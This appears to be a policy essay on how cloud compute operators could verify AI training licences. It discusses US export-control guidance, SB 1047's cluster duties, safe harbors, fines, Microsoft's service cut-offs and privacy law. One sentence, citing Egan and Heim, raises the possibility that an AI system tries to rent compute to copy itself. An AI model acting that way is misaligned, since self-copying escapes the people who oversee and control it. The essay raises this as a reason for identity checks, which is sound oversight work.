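BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out 11 warning signs and seven steps for checking customers. It mainly addresses companies that sell chips to cloud providers, but much of it would also suit a provider renting them out. The warning signs include:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the main US controls began, or received many more afterwards.
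- It has almost no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- Its address is a private home, a law office or a virtual office, or is close to that of a company on a US restricted list.
- It will not disclose where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips.
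- A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China.

The October 2022 warning sign would flag every AI company founded since then, honest or not, so it can only be a reason to investigate further. BIS generally treats warning signs this way. Under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a firm that notices one must investigate and, if it cannot resolve its doubts, should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence. An operator with doubts about an AI licence could similarly refer them to the licensing authority, which would be better placed to judge.

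The 2025 guidance recommends, among other steps, that suppliers check when the customer was founded, who owns it, and whether the order makes sense for its business. The customer should sign a statement about who will use the chips and for what, and should require its own customers to follow the same rules. BIS suggests checking the answers for inconsistencies, such as a telephone number from the wrong country, and treating a refusal to sign as a possible warning sign. Suppliers should visit the data center or use an independent auditor to confirm the information they are given about it. Data centers that can run 10 megawatts of advanced servers deserve extra scrutiny. At about 1,470 watts per H100, that is around 6,800 chips, or nine times the limit BIS set for remote access in 2026.

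The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the 2025 guidance mentions cloud providers outside the United States, whereas earlier rules and guidance referred only to American ones. Ownership checks may also soon become more demanding. In September 2025 BIS published a rule to extend restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but it has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). An operator that designed its checks around today's lists might have to trace many more owners within weeks.

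Egan and Heim give another reason to verify identities, one that banks have not had to consider. An AI system might try to rent compute to copy itself, so the operator should make sure that a real legal entity placed the order.

The staff who carry out these checks also need some independence from the sales staff. Nvidia's compliance team now reports to an export-control committee, which the company set up after its chief executive resigned in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*). A similar arrangement at a cloud provider could stop a sales director from approving a doubtful licence.

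### California's rules for computing clusters

Section 22604 of SB 1047 would have given operators their own duties whenever a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which at first meant one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. The table lists each clause and what else a licence check would need.

| Clause | What the operator would have had to do | What a licence check would add |
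|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number | The customer's owners and its licence |
| (a)(2) | Assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model | Refuse the order if there is no valid licence |
| (a)(3) | For repeated use, validate this information and make a new assessment each time | Validate it before the first use too |
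| (a)(4) | Keep the internet addresses from which the customer connects, with dates and times | Record chip-hours |
| (a)(5) | Keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request | Report an overrun without waiting for a request |
| (a)(6) | Be able to promptly shut down everything the customer uses to train or run models | Specify when to do so |
| (b) | Consider industry best practice and official guidance | Follow a binding standard for consulting the register |
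| (c) | May ask companies for corporate contact details, to avoid collecting personal data | Name somebody at the developer who can answer for the run |

The operator would have had to obtain a new customer's details, but clause (a)(3) would have required validating them only if the customer came back. A developer could therefore have trained a dangerous model in a single run before the operator had to validate its details. The bill also would have required operators to be able to shut a customer down, but not to do so in any circumstances.

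The bill's definition of a cluster left another gap. Machines counted as a cluster only if fast connections joined them and they could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. That takes about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, or 50,000 on 8-bit numbers, and the bill did not specify which to use. Even on the stricter 8-bit reading, an operator with 49,000 H100s would have had no duties, though a customer using them at 40% utilisation could reach 10^26 FLOP in 59 days.

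The cost test would have exempted larger training runs as compute got cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs about $139 million, but below $1.44 the same run would have fallen under the $100 million threshold. The bill also relied on the developer's reasonable estimate of the cost, which an operator might never have seen.

The bill did not require the attorney general to show that an operator had been careless or dishonest. But it required operators to adopt procedures and carry them out, so an operator that did both would apparently have broken no rule if a customer deceived it. An operator could have been fined up to $50,000 for a first violation, up to $100,000 for each later one, and up to $10 million for a series of related violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders, but the fines alone would have done little to deter an operator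 earning $432 million from the example run. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of its training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation, which comes to $43 million or $130 million for the same run.

Most of the argument over the bill concerned developers. An earlier draft, recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, would have required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The final version called for an ordinary statement instead, but the summary of operators' duties did not change between the two versions. A year later, California enacted SB 53, a frontier AI law by the same senator. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a way to protect the public while encouraging innovation.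 SB 53 regulates large developers but omits the earlier bill's duties for operators of computing clusters.

### Protection for operators that follow the rules

A safe harbor protects a firm from liability if it has taken specified steps. For example, when a bank reports a suspicion to the authorities in good faith, American and European law generally prevent the customer from suing over the report. The bank can still be fined for careless checks. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting provider likewise loses its protection if it ignores a valid complaint.

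Operators checking AI licences would need protection in both directions. The authority should not punish them for relying on a register that turned out to be wrong, and a developer should not be able to sue them for obeying an official order to stop. An operator might qualify by taking these steps:

1. It asks the register about the licence immediately before allocating the chips, and keeps the signed answer.
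2. It confirms that the customer is the licence holder.
3. It investigates any warning signs and refers those it cannot resolve to the authority.
4. It tracks the customer's chip-hours and stops at the limit.
5. It acts within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, when the authority withdraws the licence.

An operator that knew the register was wrong would get no protection. Operators might want to warn one another about forged licences, but competitors that exchange customer information risk breaking antitrust law. Egan and Heim therefore want the government to publish guidance on what cloud companies may share.

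The BIS rule of January 2025 for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, comes close to a safe harbor based on an official register. A foundry could not always tell whether a chip was powerful enough to need an export licence, because the designer could understate the chip's performance and the contract might forbid the foundry to examine the design. BIS now presumes that certain advanced chips need a licence. A foundry can overcome this presumption by relying on designers or packaging companies that BIS has approved, or on designers that meet other criteria. In November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS narrowed these options depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. An AI licensing authority may also have to tighten its safe harbor, but it should keep protecting runs that have already started.

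Critics of safe harbors say they encourage firms to complete the required steps and ignore everything else. The foundry rule arose from such a case. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product, and the foundry had no guidance for such orders.

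Defenders of legal protection can reply that a firm without it may avoid the customer, as banks do with risky countries, instead of investigating more carefully. Some routine checks are also useful, since a call to the regulator would have exposed the false licences in GAO's undercover purchases. The objection to checklists is stronger where the operator has to judge whether a customer is secretly training a frontier model, because a clever customer can learn the checklist. A sensible rule would therefore give operators firm protection for relying on the register, but protect their judgments about a customer's workload only if they took warning signs seriously.

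### Fines for breaking export controls

US export law sets the maximum civil fine for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A deliberate violation is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a firm from buying or selling controlled goods. BIS is more severe if managers knew about the violation or if it harmed national security, and more lenient if the firm had a good compliance programme, cooperated or reported itself.

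| Company | What it supplied | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | Chips for a Chinese packaging company on the Entity List | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Seagate (2023) | Hard drives for Huawei, for use in products such as servers | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence (2025) | Chip-design software and hardware for a Chinese military university | About $45 million | Over $140 million | About 310% |

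GlobalFoundries had failed to screen the packaging company because of a data-entry error, and reported the shipments itself. Seagate kept supplying Huawei after its two main competitors had stopped, relying on an interpretation of the rules that BIS rejected. Seagate had to accept outside audits and a fine that BIS estimated at more than twice the company's profit on the sales. Cadence pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy in which some employees hid the customer's identity by using another name for the university. The penalties rose steeply with the degree of fault, though three cases are too few to prove a pattern.

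Investigations of cloud companies have been slower. The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed, the Singapore provider suspected of sending chips to China, in 2024. By 1 December 2026 there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which relies on news reports. Several runs like the example could take place in succession during an investigation that long.

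The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by cutting off a foreign operator's chips. In 2025, BIS warned that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US interests, even if the company had broken no rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring compares this to a secondary sanction. In its November 2026 rule, BIS also threatened temporary export bans for foreigners involved in evasion. A punishment that doesn't depend on breaking a rule undermines any safe harbor, because a firm can never be sure it has done enough.

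### When it pays to refuse a customer

An operator that might be fined for a customer's breach can compare the expected fine with the profit from the contract:

expected fine = chance of a breach × chance of punishment × fine

Suppose a breach is certain to be punished, the fine is $1 billion, and there is a 0.1% chance that the customer is in breach. The expected fine is 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million, so the operator should refuse any contract that would earn it less than $1 million in profit. The table applies this threshold to contracts priced at $2 per chip-hour, assuming 20% of the price is profit.

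| Contract | Price | Profit | Chance of a breach at which the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s for 90 days | $3.3 million | $0.66 million | 0.07% |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | $28 million | 2.8% |
| The example run | $432 million | $86 million | 8.6% |

The operator would turn away the smallest customer over a 0.1% risk of cheating, but would accept the example run even at a risk of 8%. A fixed fine is therefore hardest on the customers who matter least for safety. This would be a minor problem with a licence threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because any contract that large earns far more than $1 million. With a threshold near 10^24, many universities and start-ups would need licences, and operators might not want to serve them.

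Other rules change the result for the 760-chip contract, still with a 0.1% risk of a breach.

| Rule | Expected cost of accepting | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with a fixed $1 billion fine | $1 million | Refuses |
| The same fine with a safe harbor; the steps cost $100,000, and the operator gets one wrong in 5% of cases | $150,000 | Accepts |
| Fine scaled to fault, with $10 million for an honest mistake | $10,000 | Accepts |
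| Fine of twice the contract price | $6,600 | Accepts |
| Fixed fine with a duty to serve licence holders | $1 million | Has to accept, and loses $340,000 on average |

The three rules that lead the operator to accept need not make collusion more attractive. An operator that knows its customer has no licence cannot use the safe harbor, and would pay the full $1 billion under a fine scaled to fault. A fine of twice the contract price is ten times the operator's profit, so collusion would be profitable only if the chance of punishment were below 10%. For the example run, that fine would be $864 million, not much less than the fixed fine.

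The safe harbor does reduce operators' incentive to look for better checks. Suppose an extra background investigation costs $200,000 and halves the chance of a breach. Under strict liability, it would save the operator $500,000 in expected fines, so the operator would pay for it. Under the safe harbor, it would save only $25,000, so the operator would skip it unless the authority made it one of the required steps. The authority would therefore have to keep the list of steps up to date, using what it learned from test orders and from breaches that got past the checks.

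A duty to serve licence holders makes little sense without a safe harbor, because operators would raise their prices or leave the business rather than lose money on each small contract. With a safe harbor, the 760-chip contract would earn the operator about $510,000 after expected costs, so it would usually want to accept even without the duty. The duty would then matter mainly when the operator had another reason to refuse, such as the customer competing with the operator's own AI laboratory.

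## Fairness and accountability when private firms refuse compute

When a cloud company cuts off a customer, the customer may not know who made the decision, which rule it broke or where it can appeal. In 2025 Microsoft had to explain itself after an international prosecutor, an Indian oil refiner and an Israeli military unit lost access to some of its services. AI licences should cause fewer such disputes, because a public authority would decide who may train a model and the operator would look up that decision. But public authorities also make mistakes, and an operator with its own AI laboratory could still delay a rival. Developers would therefore need written reasons for a refusal and an appeal decided within days, because a training run may last only 90 days.

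### Three disputes over Microsoft's services

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which bar American companies from providing him with services. Violations carry a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. In May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection", and that it had never suspended its services to the court itself.

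Both statements could be true, and neither shows who switched off the account. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive told the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the ICC had made the decision (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Khan was in a weak position to complain because Microsoft's customer was the court.

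Nayara Energy is an Indian refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, objecting to Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It complained that it had lost access to its own data despite having paid for its licences in full. Microsoft restored the services before the hearing on 30 July and said it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

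The judge never ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend its services to Nayara. He let Nayara withdraw its petition and return if there were further problems, according to Thyagarajan in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. Nayara nonetheless announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, Rediff (2025) reported.

In the Israeli case, Microsoft withdrew some services that no government sanction required it to withdraw. In May, Microsoft (2025) said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, obtained through mass surveillance, in Microsoft's cloud. After a new review, Microsoft disabled some of the defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services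 in September. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms of service. The summary does not record the ministry's answer.

| | ICC prosecutor | Nayara Energy | Israeli military unit |
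|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Disputed | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Legal basis | US sanctions on Khan | EU sanctions on Nayara | Microsoft's terms of service |
| Notice | Microsoft and the court were in contact from February | None, according to Nayara | Microsoft informed the ministry and invited further evidence |
| Remedy | No known appeal | Indian court | No known appeal outside Microsoft |
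| Outcome | Khan moved to a Swiss email provider; the court is replacing Microsoft Office | Microsoft restored the services within days | The ministry reportedly planned to move the data to a competitor |

The Israeli ministry had the best chance to respond, even though Microsoft was enforcing its own rules and deciding whether they had been broken. Nayara, the target of a formal decision by a public authority, says it had no warning. A public authority's decision therefore does not guarantee a fair procedure if the company that carries it out has no duty to provide one.

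### One sanction, two suppliers

Two software companies ended up acting differently after the EU sanctioned Nayara. SAP's Indian subsidiary told Nayara on 24 July that it could no longer provide support, and it did not reverse that decision. Nayara sued in September. It argued that EU sanctions did not apply because two Indian companies had made the contract under Indian law for services in India. SAP India replied that it depended on its German parent, which EU law requires to use its best efforts to keep subsidiaries from undermining sanctions. The contract also allowed SAP to suspend support if export laws required it.

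In *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, Justice Bansal (2025) refused to order SAP to resume the service while the case continued, and set the next hearing for 29 October, 97 days after SAP had stopped its support. A developer could have finished the example run on 100,000 chips in that time. The dispute was still going on in 2026, according to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*.

In June 2026, another Indian court, the Gauhati High Court, observed that foreign sanctions do not become Indian law merely because they exist. It still accepted a bank's refusal to process certain payments, partly because the contract documents required compliance with sanctions (Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026)). In India, at least, an operator could probably protect itself by writing the licence requirement into its contracts. This would be fair to developers who could read the rule in advance,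 but it would do little for those the operator wrongly judged to be unlicensed.

Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, found no public evidence that the EU had specifically ordered Microsoft to cut off or reconnect Nayara. EU guidance says that services can count as "economic resources", which companies may not supply to anyone on the sanctions list. For a multinational company with European staff, the safest response may be to suspend all services first and check what the rules require afterwards. Adobe took this approach in Venezuela in 2019. It announced that it would shut off its design software to comply with a US order, then restored the service weeks later under a US licence. Christakis wants democratic governments to agree on how sanctions apply to digital services, so that authorities can resolve conflicts quickly and customers can seek redress.

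An AI licence would be clearer than the EU's rule on economic resources because the law would restrict only one service, compute for a large training run, and not others such as the customer's email. The law should make this limit explicit. Otherwise, a nervous operator might close the whole account.

### Cut-offs involving AI compute in 2026

The most important refusals of AI compute in 2026 followed the November US rule on remote access to chips. SemiAnalysis's total of delayed and cancelled contracts does not show which customers received an explanation or a chance to object.

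Chip makers may also influence who can rent compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, a report claimed that Nvidia had allowed chips under one of its programmes to be leased only to customers it approved. Nvidia denied pausing the programme. If the report is right, a developer with a valid public licence could still need a private company's approval and have no public body to appeal to.

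Operators also cut off customers by accident. In 2026, the hosting company Railway blamed a major outage on Google Cloud, which it said had wrongly marked its account as suspended (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*). This case involved general cloud hosting, but an automated licence check could wrongly stop a training run in the same way.

### The Kadi case

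Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent 11 years on a UN terrorism list. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee named him as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets in Europe to carry out the UN's decision. Nobody showed him the evidence. The banks that applied the freeze could not have explained it to him, because they knew only that his name was on the list.

Kadi sued the EU, and in September 2008 its Court of Justice annulled the freeze as far as it concerned him, because he had been unable to learn the reasons for it or contest them effectively in court. The court reviewed the EU regulation that gave the UN listing effect in Europe, leaving the listing itself in place, and held that EU institutions must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision. It accepted that a first freeze may have to come without warning, since the target could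 otherwise move the money, but said the EU must give its reasons afterwards.

The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze. In July 2013 the court ruled for him again. A listing needed at least one reason that was specific enough and supported by evidence, and none of those against Kadi met this standard. A court could withhold secret evidence from the person concerned where security required it, but if the authorities also withheld it from the judges, the judges had to decide without it.

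The UN had already removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after a review by its Ombudsperson. The Security Council created this office in December 2009, under pressure from the 2008 judgment and other criticism. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, talks to the person seeking removal, and makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to delist has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Security Council.

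In roughly its first decade the office completed more than 80 cases, and about 70% ended in a delisting, so many listings could not survive an independent review. The share of the whole list that was wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases were probably more likely to apply, and some may have changed since the UN listed them. The office covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, and depends on governments to share their intelligence.

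A treaty body that ordered operators to refuse a developer would face the same kind of challenge. A European court might annul the EU law behind the order, and the developer could then move its run to Europe while operators elsewhere still refused it. The treaty body could reduce this risk by giving reasons for its orders and offering its own review, although the 2013 judgment shows that European judges may still want to check the evidence.

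Licensing is easier to make fair than an asset freeze. A developer applies before the run and can argue its case then, so a refusal need not come as a surprise. Withdrawing a licence during a run is more like freezing Kadi's assets, because advance warning might allow the developer to copy the model. The authority could justify an immediate stop, but it should give its reasons within days. A procedure as slow as Kadi's would be useless to a developer, whose chips and methods would be out of date long before it won.

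### Privacy and the US Constitution

Most cloud customers will never do an unlicensed run, so a check that exposed their data would mainly harm innocent people. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) asks how much the US government could require cloud providers to report about their customers. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment protects free speech, including the freedom not to speak.

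The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company may search its customers' files for its own reasons. But if it searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as a government agent. US law requires online platforms to report images of child sexual abuse that they find but does not require them to look for them. Several appeals courts have therefore treated voluntary scanning as private. If the law required cloud providers to inspect customers' training data, those searches would be much harder to defend as private. Lu points out that the leading cloud companies promise to respect the privacy of such data and sell encryption that prevents even their own staff from seeing it.

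The amendment also applies only where customers can reasonably expect privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court decided that callers had no such expectation for the numbers they dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat records of how much compute a customer bought and used the same way. Encrypted content probably has more protection, especially since the court strengthened privacy for mobile-phone data in two later cases. But there is no consensus on cloud data, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption alone does not create a right to privacy.

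Under the First Amendment, the government can generally require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if doing so is not too burdensome. A customer's use of 216 million chip-hours would probably count as such a fact, but saying that the customer's model could help hackers involves a judgement, so a court might demand a stronger justification for requiring providers to report it. Lu thinks courts would probably reject a broad law that made providers write software to get around their customers' encryption, because computer code can count as speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts settled the question. Critics reply that code that only performs a function is not speech.

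Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measures of compute and details of the transaction. A basic licence check would stay within this limit, since the operator needs to know the customer's identity, its chip-hours and the result of the register search. Microsoft's Israeli investigation suggests that business records can reveal a good deal. The reviewers found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s report, including evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, without opening the ministry's files. But Microsoft investigated only because journalists had sources with information that it could not see itself.

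Billing data would be enough to apply a limit on chip-hours, but not to judge what a customer is doing. Lu acknowledges that the easiest data to collect may not be the most closely related to danger.

Detectors that infer a workload from power use or chip counters raise a harder legal question. Operators already collect such readings to maintain their machines, so the readings resemble telephone records, but a detector would use them to find out what a customer was doing behind its encryption. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that pointing a thermal camera at a house was a search. The ruling relied heavily on the special protection given to homes, so a company with 100,000 chips could not count on it. A legislator could lower the legal risk by allowing a detector's alarm to prompt questions to the customer, but requiring a warrant before anyone opened the customer's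 files.

### When the operator is also a rival

The Constitution would not stop a cloud company from exploiting what it learns for its own business. An operator that competes with its customer can already use an order for 100,000 chips over 90 days to estimate roughly how large the customer's next model will be and when training will end. A licence might also reveal the conditions the authority had imposed and the results of safety tests. The register should withhold any licence details that the operator does not need.

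SpaceX competes with Anthropic and also rents chips to it. SpaceX can end their agreements on 90 days' notice, so it would not need to use a licence check as a pretext if it wanted the chips back. An unfair check would be more useful to an operator with a long contract that it could not otherwise end.

When chips are scarce, an operator loses little money by refusing a customer. A CoreWeave executive told the Business and Trade Committee that the company had $55 billion of unfulfilled orders in the third quarter of 2025. An operator with that backlog could turn away a developer worth $432 million and rent the chips to somebody else. It could also delay the developer without refusing, by asking for another document each week while competitors trained their models.

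An operator that has invested in a customer is tempted to treat it leniently. Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic, might accept a doubtful licence from it that they would reject from another customer. A rule that protected developers only from refusal would not cover this favouritism, so the authority would have to compare how an operator treats its own laboratory, the companies it has invested in and its other customers.

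### Possible safeguards

| Safeguard | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in writing | Shows who decided and lets the developer correct a mistake | The operator may be vague, or may not know the authority's reasons |
| Deadline for a decision | Prevents refusal by delay | A hurried operator may refuse when in doubt |
| Appeal to a public body | Gives the decision to someone with no commercial interest | Needs experts who can decide within days |
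| Continued service during an appeal | Limits the harm from a mistaken cut-off | A dangerous run may continue |
| Duty to serve licence holders | Removes commercial excuses for refusing | Hard to apply when chips are scarce |
| Barrier between compliance staff and the AI laboratory | Keeps a rival's plans from the laboratory | Senior executives supervise both |
| Published refusal figures | Can reveal favouritism | Too few orders for reliable statistics |

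Written reasons are the easiest of these to provide and would have prevented some of the confusion over Khan's email. The operator could attach the register's signed response to each refusal. The developer would appeal against the authority's decision if the response showed the licence as rejected, but the operator would have to justify the refusal if it showed the licence as approved.

A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the operator misses it. In the experiments with sanctioned names, most company-formation firms simply didn't reply. If silence counted as a refusal, an operator could reject a rival the same way. The law could instead send the case to the public body automatically after, say, five working days.

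While a developer appeals the refusal of a new order, the operator could reserve the chips without switching them on. Reserving 100,000 chips for a seven-day appeal would cost about $34 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the losing side paid, a developer without a licence would have little reason to appeal, and an operator little reason to invent objections. A start-up might not be able to risk $34 million, so the public body could waive the charge for reasonable appeals.

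A run that has already begun should normally continue, up to its licensed limit, if the dispute is about the operator's paperwork and the register still shows a valid licence.

A duty to serve would have to work like a queue, because no operator can serve everybody at once. The operator would offer licence holders its spare capacity in the order they applied, at the price it charges other customers. But Google could avoid the duty by giving more of its chips to its own laboratory, leaving less to rent. A regulator would struggle to challenge this without taking over Google's business planning. The duty would therefore protect existing contracts better than it would guarantee new ones.

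The barrier between the cloud business and the laboratory should apply to sales staff and capacity planners, since they see a customer's order before the compliance staff do. It could not fully apply to the chief executive, who is responsible for both. The law could require executives to record a reason before seeing an individual customer's plans, and give the authority access to those records.

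Published figures would be useful mainly as a prompt for further questions. Suppose an operator receives 20 licensed orders in a year, ten from rivals of its own laboratory and ten from other developers, and refuses three. If all three refusals went to rivals, this would look suspicious. But if the operator had picked three orders at random, the chance that all of them came from rivals would be:

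(10 ÷ 20) × (9 ÷ 19) × (8 ÷ 18) ≈ 10.5%

The authority would have to read the three files before accusing anyone. It should also count orders that developers withdrew after long delays, because an operator could otherwise keep its refusal rate at zero by delaying orders instead of refusing them.

Operators may also offer protections. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to "vigorously" contest any government order to halt its cloud operations in Europe, and to arrange for services to continue if it lost (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders*). Such a promise could help a European hospital keep its cloud services. But if it applied to AI licences, an unlicensed run might continue while the company argued on the developer's behalf. The right to appeal should therefore belong to the developer.

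### Applying a decision or making one

Private enforcement is easiest to justify when the firm has nothing to decide. An airline that turns away a passenger without a passport is not judging whether that person should be allowed to travel. Similarly, an operator that refused a developer because the register showed no licence would be applying a decision by a public body, which voters and courts can hold to account. The public body could not easily enforce the decision alone, because it does not control the chips. On this view, a licensing law would be more legitimate than the present situation, in which a cloud company can write its own terms of service, investigate customers and cut them off.

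Firms still have discretion wherever the public decision is incomplete. The EU named Nayara, but each supplier still had to work out which services it could provide. Under a licensing law, the operator would decide whether two customers were really one, whether a company's ownership papers were convincing and whether a chatbot service was secretly training a model. The operator would also choose how quickly to answer, and would decide many of these questions against the customer if the law punished mistakes heavily.

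The law can remove some of this discretion by limiting the grounds on which an operator may refuse. An operator could turn away a customer on licensing grounds only if the register showed that the customer had no valid licence or the customer failed to prove its identity. It would refer every other doubt to the authority, which would need enough staff to answer at any hour and would have to take the blame for delays that operators now explain as caution. But some suspicions about a workload cannot wait for an official. An operator that saw 100,000 supposedly idle chips begin training on a Saturday night might have to pause the job before consulting the authority. The law could then require the operator to notify the developer and the authority within an hour, and to resume the service if the authority did not confirm the pause within a day.
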